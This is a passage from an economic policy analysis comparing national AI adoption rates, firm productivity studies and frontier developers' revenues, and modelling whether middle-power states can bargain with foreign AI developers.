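The newest figures cover April to June 2026. Microsoft put AI adoption at 18.8% worldwide and 40.6% in South Korea, according to Nam (2026), in *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*. The United Arab Emirates ranks first in every account, at 73.3% according to Nam and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), in *UAE Tops Global Use of Generative AI*. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), in *Microsoft Report*, gave 70.1%, but Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) lists that as the figure for January to March, so 73.3% is the newer one.

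| Share of people aged 15–64 using AI (%) | Mid-2025 | Early 2026 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 58.6 | 63.4 | 64.3 |
| France | 40.9 | 47.8 | 49.6 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| South Korea | 25.9 | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| Canada | 33.5 | 37.3 | 38.5 |
| United States | 26.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| Germany | 26.5 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Japan | 16.8 | 22.5 | 24.7 |
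| World | 15.1 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

Japan's mid-2025 figure is calculated from Microsoft's statement that use there had grown 34.1% by early 2026. The United States ranked 23rd in mid-2025 and 21st a year later.

### Web traffic and surveys

In *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, Mollins, Descubes and colleagues (2026) at the OECD's AI policy site divided the estimated number of people in each country who visit ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by the country's whole population. The visitor estimates came from Similarweb, which tracks web traffic. The average for the countries in the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group linked to the OECD, rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026.

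They warn that estimates for small countries are uncertain and that the method covers only consumers who visit chatbot sites. It misses AI built into other software and AI that companies use through an API, which lets one program send work to another.

Web traffic and Windows records give similar estimates of AI use in Singapore. Mollins and colleagues estimate that 63% of the population used AI in January 2026, and Microsoft estimates that 60.9% of working-age people did in the second half of 2025. Their estimates of growth differ, however. Mollins and colleagues put use at only 36% at the start of 2025, while Microsoft put it at 58.6% by the middle of that year, using data going back to late 2024. Both can be right only if almost all of Singapore's growth happened in the first few months of 2025. That seems unlikely, which is a reason to trust these sources more on which countries use AI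 most than on how fast use is growing.

Surveys ask people directly about their AI use, so in principle they can pick up use on phones and at work. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, runs one. Mollins and colleagues call such surveys useful but point out that they cover few countries, come out infrequently and are hard to adjust as the technology changes. A programmer who answers a 2023 question about chatbots in 2026 may not mention an agent that edits code overnight. Respondents may also not know that a product they use contains AI.

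Surveys are most useful for comparisons within a country. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites nationally representative American surveys in which AI spread faster among working-age adults than the internet had at the same stage. It also lists reported AI use by American industry, from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and in agriculture. That gap is wider than the one between the United States and Japan in Microsoft's table, so a national average can reflect a country's mix of industries more than its people's enthusiasm for AI.

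### How far behind is Japan?

Usage lag, a measure from the adoption literature, is the time since the United States last used a technology as much as another country does now. It can also be applied to AI. AI usage in Japan was 24.7% in mid-2026. The earliest American figure in Microsoft's series, from mid-2025, is already higher at 26.3%, so Japan is more than a year behind.

The length of Japan's lag depends on how fast American use was growing before the series began. American use rose by two percentage points in the second half of 2025. At that pace, it would have taken about five months to climb from 24.7% to 26.3%, which makes Japan's lag about 17 months. At the faster average pace of the year to mid-2026, it would have taken about three months, which makes the lag about 15 months. Microsoft's reporting periods also vary in length, so either estimate could be off by a few months.

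Germany, at 32.3%, is little more than a month behind the United States, which is at 33.0%. South Korea, at 40.6%, is ahead of both. It was slightly behind the United States in mid-2025, with 25.9% against 26.3%, but ahead in the second half of that year, with 30.7% against 28.3%. If its use rose steadily over the following three months, South Korea passed today's American level around the start of February 2026, which would put the United States about five months behind.

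Japan's lag of 15 to 17 months is not especially short relative to the age of chatbots. It is much shorter than the lags of years and decades that Comin and colleagues found for older technologies, but that is partly because chatbots are so new. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so no country could have been more than about three and a half years behind in mid-2026. Japan's lag is more than a third of that maximum. By comparison, the average internet lag in 2002 was about half of the longest then possible, and that average included very poor countries as well as rich ones.

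Japan seems to be catching up after a late start rather than settling into light use of AI. Its user share rose from 64% of America's in mid-2025 to 75% a year later.

Microsoft attributes much of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to models that work better in local languages. South Korean use rose by about five points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) cites a finding that countries whose languages are common in training data have taken up AI at about twice the rate of others. An adopter state can train teachers and connect villages, but if language quality matters that much, its progress also depends partly on what foreign companies choose to train their models on.

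### Counting users and counting use

None of this measures intensity of use in Comin and Mestieri's sense. Microsoft's measure counts a student who asks for a birthday poem and a programmer with agents working all day as one user each. If 600 of the 1,000 workers in one country use a chatbot for five minutes a week, their use totals 50 hours. If 300 of the 1,000 workers in another country use AI for five hours a week, the total is 1,500 hours, so the second country has half as many users but 30 times as much use. The measure also leaves out a bank whose computers send a model thousands of documents every night without any employee opening a chatbot. Microsoft's report mentions rising "intensity of use" among the leading economies, but its evidence is that 26 of them now have more than 30% of people using AI, which is also a count of users.

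Developers' records come closer. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compares how much each country's working-age people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, with what the size of its population would lead one to expect. Israel's score of 7 means seven times the expected amount. The top five look quite different from Microsoft's:

| | Rank by Claude use per head, 2025 | Score | Rank by share of people using AI, mid-2025 |
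|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| Singapore | 2 | 4.57 | 2 |
| Australia | 3 | 4.10 | 11 |
| New Zealand | 4 | 4.05 | 7 |
| South Korea | 5 | 3.73 | 25 |

The UAE, Norway, Ireland and France were in Microsoft's top five but are not in this one. South Korea was already a heavy user of Claude when Microsoft ranked it 25th. The ranking therefore changes with depth of use, and only Singapore is near the top of both. The United States is in neither top five.

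The index covers only Claude, however, so France's place in it may reflect a preference for other chatbots. It includes free accounts and the paid Pro plan for individuals but not business contracts. According to *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI ranks countries by ChatGPT messages per head, using a sample of consumer accounts, but does not publish the amounts. Its ranking therefore shows that one country is ahead of another, but not whether it is ahead by 5% or by a factor of five.

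Murugan and colleagues compared the developers' data with Microsoft's. They first scored 141 countries by how much of people's work AI could speed up, given the jobs they do. The scores run from 0.14 in Burundi, where most people farm, to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has a very large finance industry. A score 0.10 higher is associated with a share of users 19 percentage points higher on Microsoft's measure, and with 12 times as much use of Claude per head. A rise of 19 points from, say, 10% to 29% is less than a threefold increase. Countries therefore appear to differ far more in how much they use AI than in how many of their people have tried it, though the data on amount of use come from one company.

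Evidence on how deeply firms use AI is less complete. Vivek (2026) reports in *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* that in July 2026 fewer than 4.5% of commercial customers of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office software, were paying for its Copilot assistant, and far fewer used it weekly. PYMNTS reported in *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows* (2026) that daily users had grown more than fivefold by late October. Both reports can be accurate if Copilot is growing quickly from a small base. Neither gives figures by country.

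Microsoft counts Taiwan among the leaders in AI adoption at work but finds that employees are adopting AI faster than their companies are planning for it (Jing 2026, *Taiwan outpaces world in AI adoption, but firms lack strategy, Microsoft finds*). This resembles the early electric factories in Ding's account, which installed the new motors before redesigning their floors.

Deep use is easiest to see in software, because programmers record their changes on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site for storing and sharing code. Coding agents contributed to 83,000 merged changes there in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. Microsoft does not split that count by country, but it reports that Japanese developers uploaded 129% more code changes in early 2026 than a year before, compared with 78% more worldwide. Japan ranked only 48th by share of people using AI at the time. The upload figures measure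 growth in uploads, not their level, and include code that people wrote themselves, so they are only weak evidence that Japanese use may be deeper than the ranking suggests.

People in different countries also use AI for different purposes. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* analyzes records of real conversations and finds that schooling is the most common use across countries. Its share is higher in poorer countries, while the share of leisure use rises with national income. Homework help might benefit Nigeria in ten years but would do little for its output this year.

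No one publishes comparable figures on how much each country's businesses spend on AI. Microsoft's user share, the Claude index, OpenAI's rankings and the web-traffic study all describe individuals. This is a serious gap for testing claim A, because the case for adoption rests mainly on how hospitals, factories and ministries use AI.

### Hosts, users and the gap between rich and poor

The available evidence suggests that the countries hosting frontier AI developers are not the ones that use AI most widely. The United States hosts most of these developers but ranks 21st in AI use. China, the other main host, had 15.4% adoption in Microsoft's first report, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), though Microsoft has only partial data on China. The UAE, Singapore, Ireland, France and Norway lead the ranking, and none of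 them hosts a frontier developer.

Income is a much better guide to AI use. Misra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between countries' rank by GDP per head and their rank by share of AI users. The United States has a smaller share of users than its income would predict. On the Claude index, a country twice as rich per head as another uses Claude about 60% more. Microsoft (2026) adds that the countries with the highest use invested early in digital infrastructure, skills training and government use of AI. A middle power can do these things without training a model, which gives some support to the modest version of claim A, but the figures cannot separate the effect of the policies from the effect of being rich.

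The gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries is growing. Microsoft compares the Global North, meaning the advanced economies, with the Global South. In mid-2025, the share of working-age people using AI was 9.8 percentage points higher in the North. The gap grew to 10.6 points in the second half of the year, 12.1 in early 2026 and 12.6 in mid-2026, when the shares were 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South.

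The share of people using AI in the South was 57% of the share in the North in mid-2025 and 56% a year later. Both shares are growing at about the same percentage rate, so the gap in percentage points is widening because the North's share is larger. Comin and Mestieri measured intensity of use in ratios, and by that measure the South is holding its position without catching up. The South may be further behind in use per person, which varies steeply in Anthropic's data.

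Much of the gap in AI use between North and South reflects differences in basic digital skills and internet access. Microsoft's early-2026 report estimates that 70.1% of people in the North have basic digital skills, against 48.2% in the South, where a third of people also lack internet access. If people with those skills had used AI at the same rate in the South as in the North, the South's overall rate would have been about 19% instead of 15.4%, still almost nine points behind the North. Roughly 70% of the gap is therefore associated with a shortage of internet access and schooling that has little to do with AI. For middle powers such as Kenya and Nigeria, the cheapest way to raise AI use may be to spend money on electricity, internet access and schools.

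## Studies of who gains: productivity, growth and developers' revenue

A country that uses more AI pays more to foreign developers each year. Whether the country benefits overall depends on how much more its firms produce and how much of the extra value the developers charge for.

### Firms and workplaces

The firm study closest to the situation of middle powers is *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, and the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm. It uses data on more than 12,000 firms. Well-run firms are both more productive and quicker to adopt new tools, so simply comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would mislead. The economists instead matched European firms with similar American ones and used the American firms' adoption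 rate to predict the European firms' rate, because good management at a European firm can't have caused American firms to adopt AI.

By this method, AI raised output per worker by about 4%, with no sign of job losses in the short run. Medium and large firms got most of the gain. The gain was 5.9 percentage points larger when a firm put an extra percentage point of its investment into training, and 2.4 points larger when it put an extra point into software and data. These results are similar to what one would expect from Ding's account of ordinary engineers and machine tools.

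If industries in which Americans adopt AI quickly are also doing well for some other reason, such as rising demand, the 4% includes the effect of that too. Among euro-area firms more generally, AI use correlates with higher productivity and faster turnover growth, especially where firms use it intensively, but this doesn't show that AI causes either.

Workers can also save time with AI without any change in their pay or hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official pay and hours records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. But two years after ChatGPT appeared, chatbots had changed neither earnings nor recorded hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 1%. Denmark has high wages, good data and willing employers,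 so the result is a reason to doubt that returns will come quickly. The study covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, not agents that work alone for hours.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed about 5,000 customer-support agents while their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Novices gained most, and the best agents gained little.

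Most of these agents worked in the Philippines, and the company was American. If a Filipino agent resolves 15% more problems an hour for the same wage, the saving goes to the company. The Philippines gains only if wages rise or cheaper support brings more work there, and it loses if the company needs fewer agents. A study of one workplace can measure the productivity gain very well without showing which country receives it.

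Many buyers have been disappointed so far. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies from which the consultancy Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after firms invested in AI. Surveys of managers measure productivity only crudely, but they show what managers think when they decide whether to renew a contract.

### Projections for whole economies

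Economists turn results like these into national forecasts mostly by multiplication. Suppose AI makes workers 30% more productive at the tasks it can help with, those tasks make up 35% of work, and 40% of firms use AI within ten years. The economy then gains 0.30 × 0.35 × 0.40, or about 4%, over the decade. If only 20% of firms use AI, the gain is about 2%.

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) at the OECD made a more careful projection for the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies, in *Macroeconomic Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 Economies*. They projected that AI would add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries best placed to benefit. These include the United States and Britain, because they have large finance and technology industries and are likely to adopt AI quickly. The projected gains for several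 other G7 countries are up to 50% smaller because those countries have fewer such industries and are assumed to adopt AI more slowly.

So Britain, which hosts no developer in the sense used here, can end up with gains close to those of the United States. That supports the modest version of claim A, that countries gain from using foreign AI. It provides little evidence about the strong version, because the calculation counts what firms gain by using AI but not what developers earn by selling it. The models also assume a rate of adoption, so they can estimate how much Italy would gain by adopting AI as fast as Britain, but not whether it can.

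In *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) projected the gains from AI for groups of countries based on how much of their work AI can affect, how prepared they are, and how easily they can get the data and technology. In the projection, advanced economies gain more than twice as much as low-income countries. Better preparation and access narrow the gap but do not close it, mainly because AI can help with less of the work that people do in poor countries.

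The multiplication above gives a rough estimate of what a country would lose without the best models. If it had to use models that raise productivity by 20% at each task instead of 30%, its gain over the decade would fall from about 4% to just under 3%, which is still a gain but a seriously reduced one. This estimate assumes an orderly switch. A firm that had rebuilt its work around one model and suddenly lost it would do much worse for a while.

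Another IMF paper relevant to claim B, *AI and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025), estimates that AI will raise European productivity by only about 1% over five years. That gain falls by more than 30% if rules on professional licences, data privacy and AI safety halve AI's effect in the jobs and industries they cover. A local rule may therefore reduce a state's output, a loss that a rule changing only how developers test their models would largely avoid. The halving is an assumption, though, so the result doesn't show how much European rules actually reduce the gain.

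All these projections date from 2025 and use experiments with older models, so their totals are probably too low. The projected differences between countries may stay accurate longer, because they come from the jobs people do in each country.

### What innovators have kept in the past

The American economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices. This is the estimate people most often quote in arguments about who gets the value of a new technology.

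An innovator initially keeps about 7% of the value, and this share shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals copy the idea or find something better. Suppose a new machine saves its users a million dollars every year. The inventor earns about $70,000 in the first year, $56,000 in the second, and only about $7,500 in the eleventh. Over all years, with distant ones given less weight, the inventor's share is roughly 2%.

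If AI follows this pattern, developers will earn little profit from building it, but countries that import it could still send a lot of money abroad. Nordhaus measured only profit above the normal return on investment, whereas an importing country pays the full price. When a German firm pays an American developer $100, most of the money may go to the owners of data centres and chips, leaving the developer with little, but the whole $100 still leaves Germany. When an American firm pays the same developer, much of the $100 becomes income for other Americans.

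### Developers' accounts

Anthropic's IPO filings let us compare AI with this history. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025. Revenue then reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The figures below combine Rijo's with those in *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) and *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

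| Anthropic | Revenue ($ billion) | Computing costs as % of revenue | Operating profit or loss as % of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 | 160 | −176 |
| January–March 2026 | 4.7 | 72 | −35 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.6 | 48 | +8 |
| July–September 2026 | 17.0 | 58 | −3 |

The computing costs cover research and training as well as answering customers. Anthropic made an operating profit in only one of these periods, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then fell back into loss. According to Sacra, Anthropic blamed the third quarter's lower margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion.

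On these accounts, developers have so far lost money, which is broadly consistent with Nordhaus's findings. Competition is part of the reason. Sacra reports that Anthropic's price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, that OpenAI has cut prices aggressively, and that companies often move work between the two when a new model comes out. Chinese developers add to the competition by releasing models that anyone can download.

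Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. If that sum represents future profits, and profits are 2.2% of the social value, then Claude has to be worth about $44 trillion to the world. At a discount rate of 5%, that means benefits of $2.2 trillion a year for ever, nearly 2% of world output, from one company's models. Its rivals' models would have to be worth trillions more. AI may be that valuable. If it isn't, investors either expect developers to keep far more than 2% of the value or are paying too much.

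Some of those investors are funds from middle powers. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC co-led a February 2026 funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, also took part. By late May the value of their stakes had more than doubled on paper. Singapore thus shares in the profits of building AI without building it, but it does so as a shareholder rather than as a heavy user of chatbots.

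Companies between the developer and its customers also gain. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. Dina quotes Anthropic's filing on one of the contracts: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, resell its models and supply its computing. A developer can therefore lose money while the American economy gains a great deal from it.

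### Where the paying customers are

For middle powers, the most useful number in the filings is revenue by region. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a newswire item on Eastmoney, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). That is roughly $1.5 billion from all other countries combined.

American customers accounted for most spending on Claude, but nearly 80% of its consumer use came from outside the United States in September 2025, Malay Mail (2025) reported. Less than 20% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from subscriptions, and most came from businesses that pay by the amount of computing they use. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so American customers spent around six times as much on Claude per dollar of output as customers elsewhere, although the country ranks only 21st by share of people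 using AI.

Part of the difference may come from bookkeeping. Dina reports that just two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. If an American software company builds Claude into a product that a Dutch bank uses, the software company's payments to Anthropic are probably recorded in the filing as American revenue. The same could be true of some sales through Amazon and Google, which with other distributors accounted for about 47% of the total. The true foreign share of paid use is therefore likely to be higher than a third. One company's accounts are also weak evidence about an industry, and Anthropic sells more to businesses than OpenAI does.

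### An illustration: the gain against the bill

The numbers in this example are hypothetical, apart from the prices and the 4% productivity gain. A middle power has 20 million workers and produces $2 trillion a year. Firms that employ 5 million of those workers and produce a quarter of the output adopt foreign AI and become 4% more productive, as in the European study. The country gains 4% of $500 billion, or $20 billion a year.

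| AI spending per worker per month | Yearly bill ($ billion) | Gain minus bill ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1.2 | 18.8 |
| $200 | 12 | 8 |
| $333 | 20 | 0 |
| $500 | 30 | −10 |

Anthropic charges $20 a month for a basic business seat with annual billing and $200 for its largest individual plan. The break-even price is $333 per worker per month if AI brings a 4% improvement, and $83 if it brings 1%. If firms also spend $10 billion a year on training and new software, the break-even price with a 4% improvement falls to $167. That additional spending stays in the country, but it uses people and equipment that could have produced something else.

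At today's basic prices the country keeps 94% of the gain, but prices may not stay there. Suppliers charge for agents by the amount of work done, so spending can rise even if the number of users doesn't. A sole supplier could also charge up to $333 before its customers were better off without it. Competition prevents this, so a country whose government or habits confine it to one supplier loses some of that protection.

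If the supplier cuts the country off and the country's firms switch to a free open model that delivers three-quarters of the gain, the country loses more than the supplier. The country's net gain falls from $18.8 billion a year to $15 billion, a loss of $3.8 billion. The supplier loses $1.2 billion in sales, and less than that in profit.

Foreign customers' actual spending on Anthropic's AI is still tiny. If a third of the company's revenue still came from abroad in the third quarter of 2026, they were paying it about $23 billion a year, or about 0.03% of economic output outside the United States. Even a very small productivity gain would cover that. However, Anthropic's sales that quarter were about 12 times those of a year earlier, and a few more years of such growth would make the spending significant.

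### The disagreement

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI, makes the clearest argument for expecting adopters to do well, in a plan for middle powers. It argues that AI creates economic value only when combined with things like factories, manual work, expert know-how, trusted brands and supplier relationships. Makers of general-purpose technologies have often kept only a small part of the value, and several developers selling similar products may push each other's prices down. Most of the factories and workers are outside the United States, so most of the value should arise there too.

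The writer hopes for this but doesn't forecast it. In the same post, the writer expects that, by default, the United States will become economically dominant, perhaps producing 99% of world output. Each step can also fail separately. Developers' accounts suggest that the first is sound. The second is doubtful at present because, although the factories may be abroad, two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue is American. A machine-tool maker in Stuttgart has to use AI before its know-how can help it earn money from the technology.

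Leicht disagrees, and said in a June 2026 interview with Reed that countries that don't build frontier models will by default "capture all the risk" and get as little of the benefit as possible. In *The Awareness Gap*, he explains how this could happen. Some jobs can move abroad or be replaced by software, wherever that software runs. A middle power could lose those jobs while its remaining firms don't adopt AI widely enough to make up for the loss. It would then have less tax revenue to support the people who lost their jobs, and it could not tax the developers as easily as Washington can.

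His argument about time is more original. He told Reed that a lead of a few months in AI matters little if a new material takes 24 months to reach the production line, but matters more as research and manufacturing speed up. The country with the better model then designs a better product, tests it, feeds the results back into the model and starts again, always a few months ahead. It may also patent the discoveries first. On this view, today's small import bill is not reassuring, because the damage comes from losing markets.

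The Canadian company Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, is a small example of how that could happen. Spellbook built on Claude. Anthropic then launched Claude for Legal, which does the same kind of work, and Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Spellbook's know-how was the sort of complementary input that Forethought's writer has in mind, and Anthropic entered its market anyway. Spellbook was able to switch to another developer's models, though.

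The two positions are closer than they sound, since Leicht and Forethought would probably both favour an economy like Germany's over one that depends on call centres. Leicht concedes that middle powers might capture much of the revenue downstream, and he has argued that Germany or Japan could do very well by buying cheap intelligence and applying it to their factories. He advises against relying on office services that AI can replace. Forethought's list of inputs also leans towards physical ones.

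### Observations that would separate the two views

| What to watch | If adopters collect most of the gains | If builders do |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' profit margins | Stay low as revenue grows | Rise and stay high |
| Software and service firms in middle powers | Build on AI and keep their customers | Lose them to developers' own products |
| Productivity of foreign firms that spend as much on AI as American rivals | Keeps pace | Falls behind |
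| Tax receipts in countries that use AI heavily | Grow with output | Shrink as jobs go |

Developers' margins are the easiest measure to follow now that Anthropic files quarterly accounts, but they exclude the profits of the companies that supply computing. An analysis based on margins should also include those of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chipmakers.

The most informative comparison is between firms that spend the same amount on AI. If American productivity simply grows faster than Canada's, the cause may be that American firms buy more AI, and Canada's remedy would be to buy more too. Leicht's compounding advantage requires that a Canadian firm with the same budget fall behind because it gets the best models later or on worse terms. So far Canadian firms have usually been able to buy the same models as their American competitors, so there has been little for such a study to measure.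 The Danish results suggest that the problem for now is that employers have not found a use for the hour or so a week that their workers save.

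## Theory: when a buyer has power over a seller

Foreign customers supplied about a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of them use its models to get more work done, so both sides would lose if the trade stopped. Claim B depends on which side would lose more and on whether each believes the other would stop trading.

### Who can do without whom

When two countries both gain from trade, either can hurt the other by stopping it. The country that would suffer less, and could more easily find another partner, can use that threat to get its way. The economist Albert Hirschman set out this idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) and called it the influence effect.

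His main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for little more than 1% of Germany's. Germany gained this position partly by buying Bulgarian crops, often for more than the world price, which left the growers with few other customers who would pay as much. A buyer can therefore have great power over a seller if it makes up a large part of the seller's business and can replace what it buys.

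Most middle powers meet neither condition with frontier AI. A third of Anthropic's revenue comes from abroad, but it is spread over many countries. Heavy use also makes a model harder to replace, which can easily put the buyer in Bulgaria's position.

### Control of the hubs

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) describe a kind of power that depends less on how much two countries trade than on control of the few central points, or hubs, that many international networks run through. Banks, for example, arrange most cross-border payments through one messaging service, SWIFT. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about everyone who uses it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut users out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the result as a bargaining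 advantage over others in the system.

A state also needs domestic laws that let it use the hub in this way. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could both collect information from financial messaging and cut other countries off from it. With internet traffic, the United States could collect information but had no legal means of cutting other countries off. It evidently has such means with AI, as the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models showed.

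When a thousand foreign hospitals depend on an American company's servers, those servers become a more important hub, and they are subject to American law. More use abroad therefore gives Washington more of this kind of power. Farrell and Newman make an exception for goods with many suppliers and no shared network, such as ordinary commodities. Models could become like commodities if several were equally good, but the chips and data centres they run on are harder to replace.

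Farrell and Newman distinguish hub control from market power, which is a state's ability to set conditions for access to a large market. An adopter state might have market power.

### The five conditions for a Brussels Effect

The best-known theory of market power in regulation is the "Brussels Effect." Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term for the way EU rules spread around the world without a treaty. A company that must follow a strict rule in Europe may find it cheaper to follow the same rule everywhere, which researchers call the de facto effect. The de jure effect occurs when other governments copy the rule into their own laws. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the EU's data-protection law had both effects, and its AI rules were likely to have both in part.

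Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto effect. Frontier AI meets some of them better than others.

**A buyer has more power when its market is large.** The EU has 450 million consumers and large public purchasing budgets (Christoph 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*). No other middle power has a rich market of that size. Singapore is among the heaviest users of AI per head, but a developer could lose all its Singaporean customers with little effect on its business.

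A state needs regulatory capacity, meaning experts who can tell whether a company is complying and legal powers to act if it is not. According to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, order their removal from the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

**Strict rules.** A rule doesn't change what companies do if they already face one at least as strict elsewhere. The EU's safety duties start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law, so they reach more models. It is harder to judge how strict the duties are in practice. The London law firm Slaughter and May (2026) reported in September that many of the issues most important to providers were still unclear.

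Rules work best on inelastic targets, which can't move away. A bank can escape a tax by moving its trading to another city, but European consumers, including users of AI, will still be in Europe after a new product rule. AI training does not take place in Europe, however, so the EU can influence it only by setting conditions on the finished product.

**Non-divisibility** means that the company finds it costly to follow the rule in one market and ignore it in others. Most of the dispute about AI concerns this condition.

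*Brussels effect or experimentalism* says the EU's hope of setting a worldwide standard for AI is based on the Brussels Effect. The EU has had little success with the de jure part of that effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. The study in *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, found that Peru had laws echoing the EU's and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones.

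### A simple bargaining model

Bradford's conditions describe when a company will obey a rule that it expects the state to enforce. A developer may reasonably doubt that a state which relies on its models would really ban them. The following inequality includes that doubt:

The developer complies if C < p × L.

A developer will comply with a state's demand when the cost of complying, C, is less than p × L, where p is the probability that the state would really exclude the developer and L is the profit the developer would lose if it did. L equals sales in that country minus the cost of serving them, so even a company that is losing money overall has something at risk. If L is $600 million a year and p is one half, the developer will spend up to $300 million a year to satisfy the state.

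The state would lose by excluding the developer too. Call its economic loss D and the harm it expects from retaliation by the developer's home government R. It will go ahead only if it values doing so at more than D + R. The developer can't see that value. Suppose it thinks that any figure from zero up to some maximum V is equally likely. Then:

p = 1 − (D + R)/V, or zero if D + R is more than V.

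The imaginary middle power from the previous section, with 20 million workers and $2 trillion of output, shows what happens as AI use spreads. Every 5 million workers who use foreign AI add $20 billion a year to output and cost $1.2 billion in fees. Suppose half the fees are profit for the developer, V is $10 billion and R is $1 billion. If the state excludes the developer, the country's firms switch to a free open model, which delivers three-quarters of the gain in one version of the example and nine-tenths in the other. All the numbers are illustrative.

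| Workers using the foreign AI (millions) | Developer's profit at risk ($ billion a year) | Chance of exclusion, weak substitute | Most the developer would pay to comply ($ billion) | Chance of exclusion, good substitute | Most the developer would pay to comply ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.3 | 71% | 0.21 | 86% | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 52% | 0.31 | 82% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 14% | 0.17 | 74% | 0.89 |
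| 15 | 1.8 | 0% | 0 | 66% | 1.19 |

With the weak substitute, influence rises and then falls as use grows. At 15 million users the developer has three times as much to lose as at 5 million, but it knows the state won't act, because exclusion would cost the state $11.4 billion a year before any retaliation. With the good substitute, influence keeps growing. The two cases differ in the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and open or cheap alternatives. Claim B is therefore most plausible when the frontier premium is small, but that is also when a country has least reason to care about access to the best models.

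Leicht's *Import Imperatives* gives reasons to think the premium will be large. In a crowded market, a firm using a slightly worse model may lose its customers to a rival using a better one. Officials would have to cope with large numbers of AI-written legal filings, and network defenders would face attackers using nearly the best models available. If he is right, wider use will mostly make threats of exclusion less believable.

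A rival frontier developer can also serve as a substitute, as OpenAI did when Spellbook moved much of its spending away from Anthropic. This helps a state that makes demands of a single company. It also helps a state that sets a general rule if one developer accepts it, since that developer can then take the others' customers. If all the developers refuse together, or Washington tells them to, the state has to fall back on open models.

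### What acting together changes

Suppose ten such states, each with 10 million users and only the weak substitute, bind themselves to exclude a developer together. The developer now has $12 billion of profit at risk. If each state's losses are the same as before, the chance of exclusion is still 14%, but the developer would pay up to $1.7 billion to comply, ten times as much as for one state. If Washington finds it harder to punish ten countries than one, and expected retaliation falls to $0.5 billion each, the developer would pay up to about $2.3 billion. A coalition of states with 15 million users each would still get nothing unless substitutes improved, even if Washington did not retaliate, because each member would lose $11.4 billion a year by excluding the developer, and the developer thinks exclusion is worth at most $10 billion to any of them.

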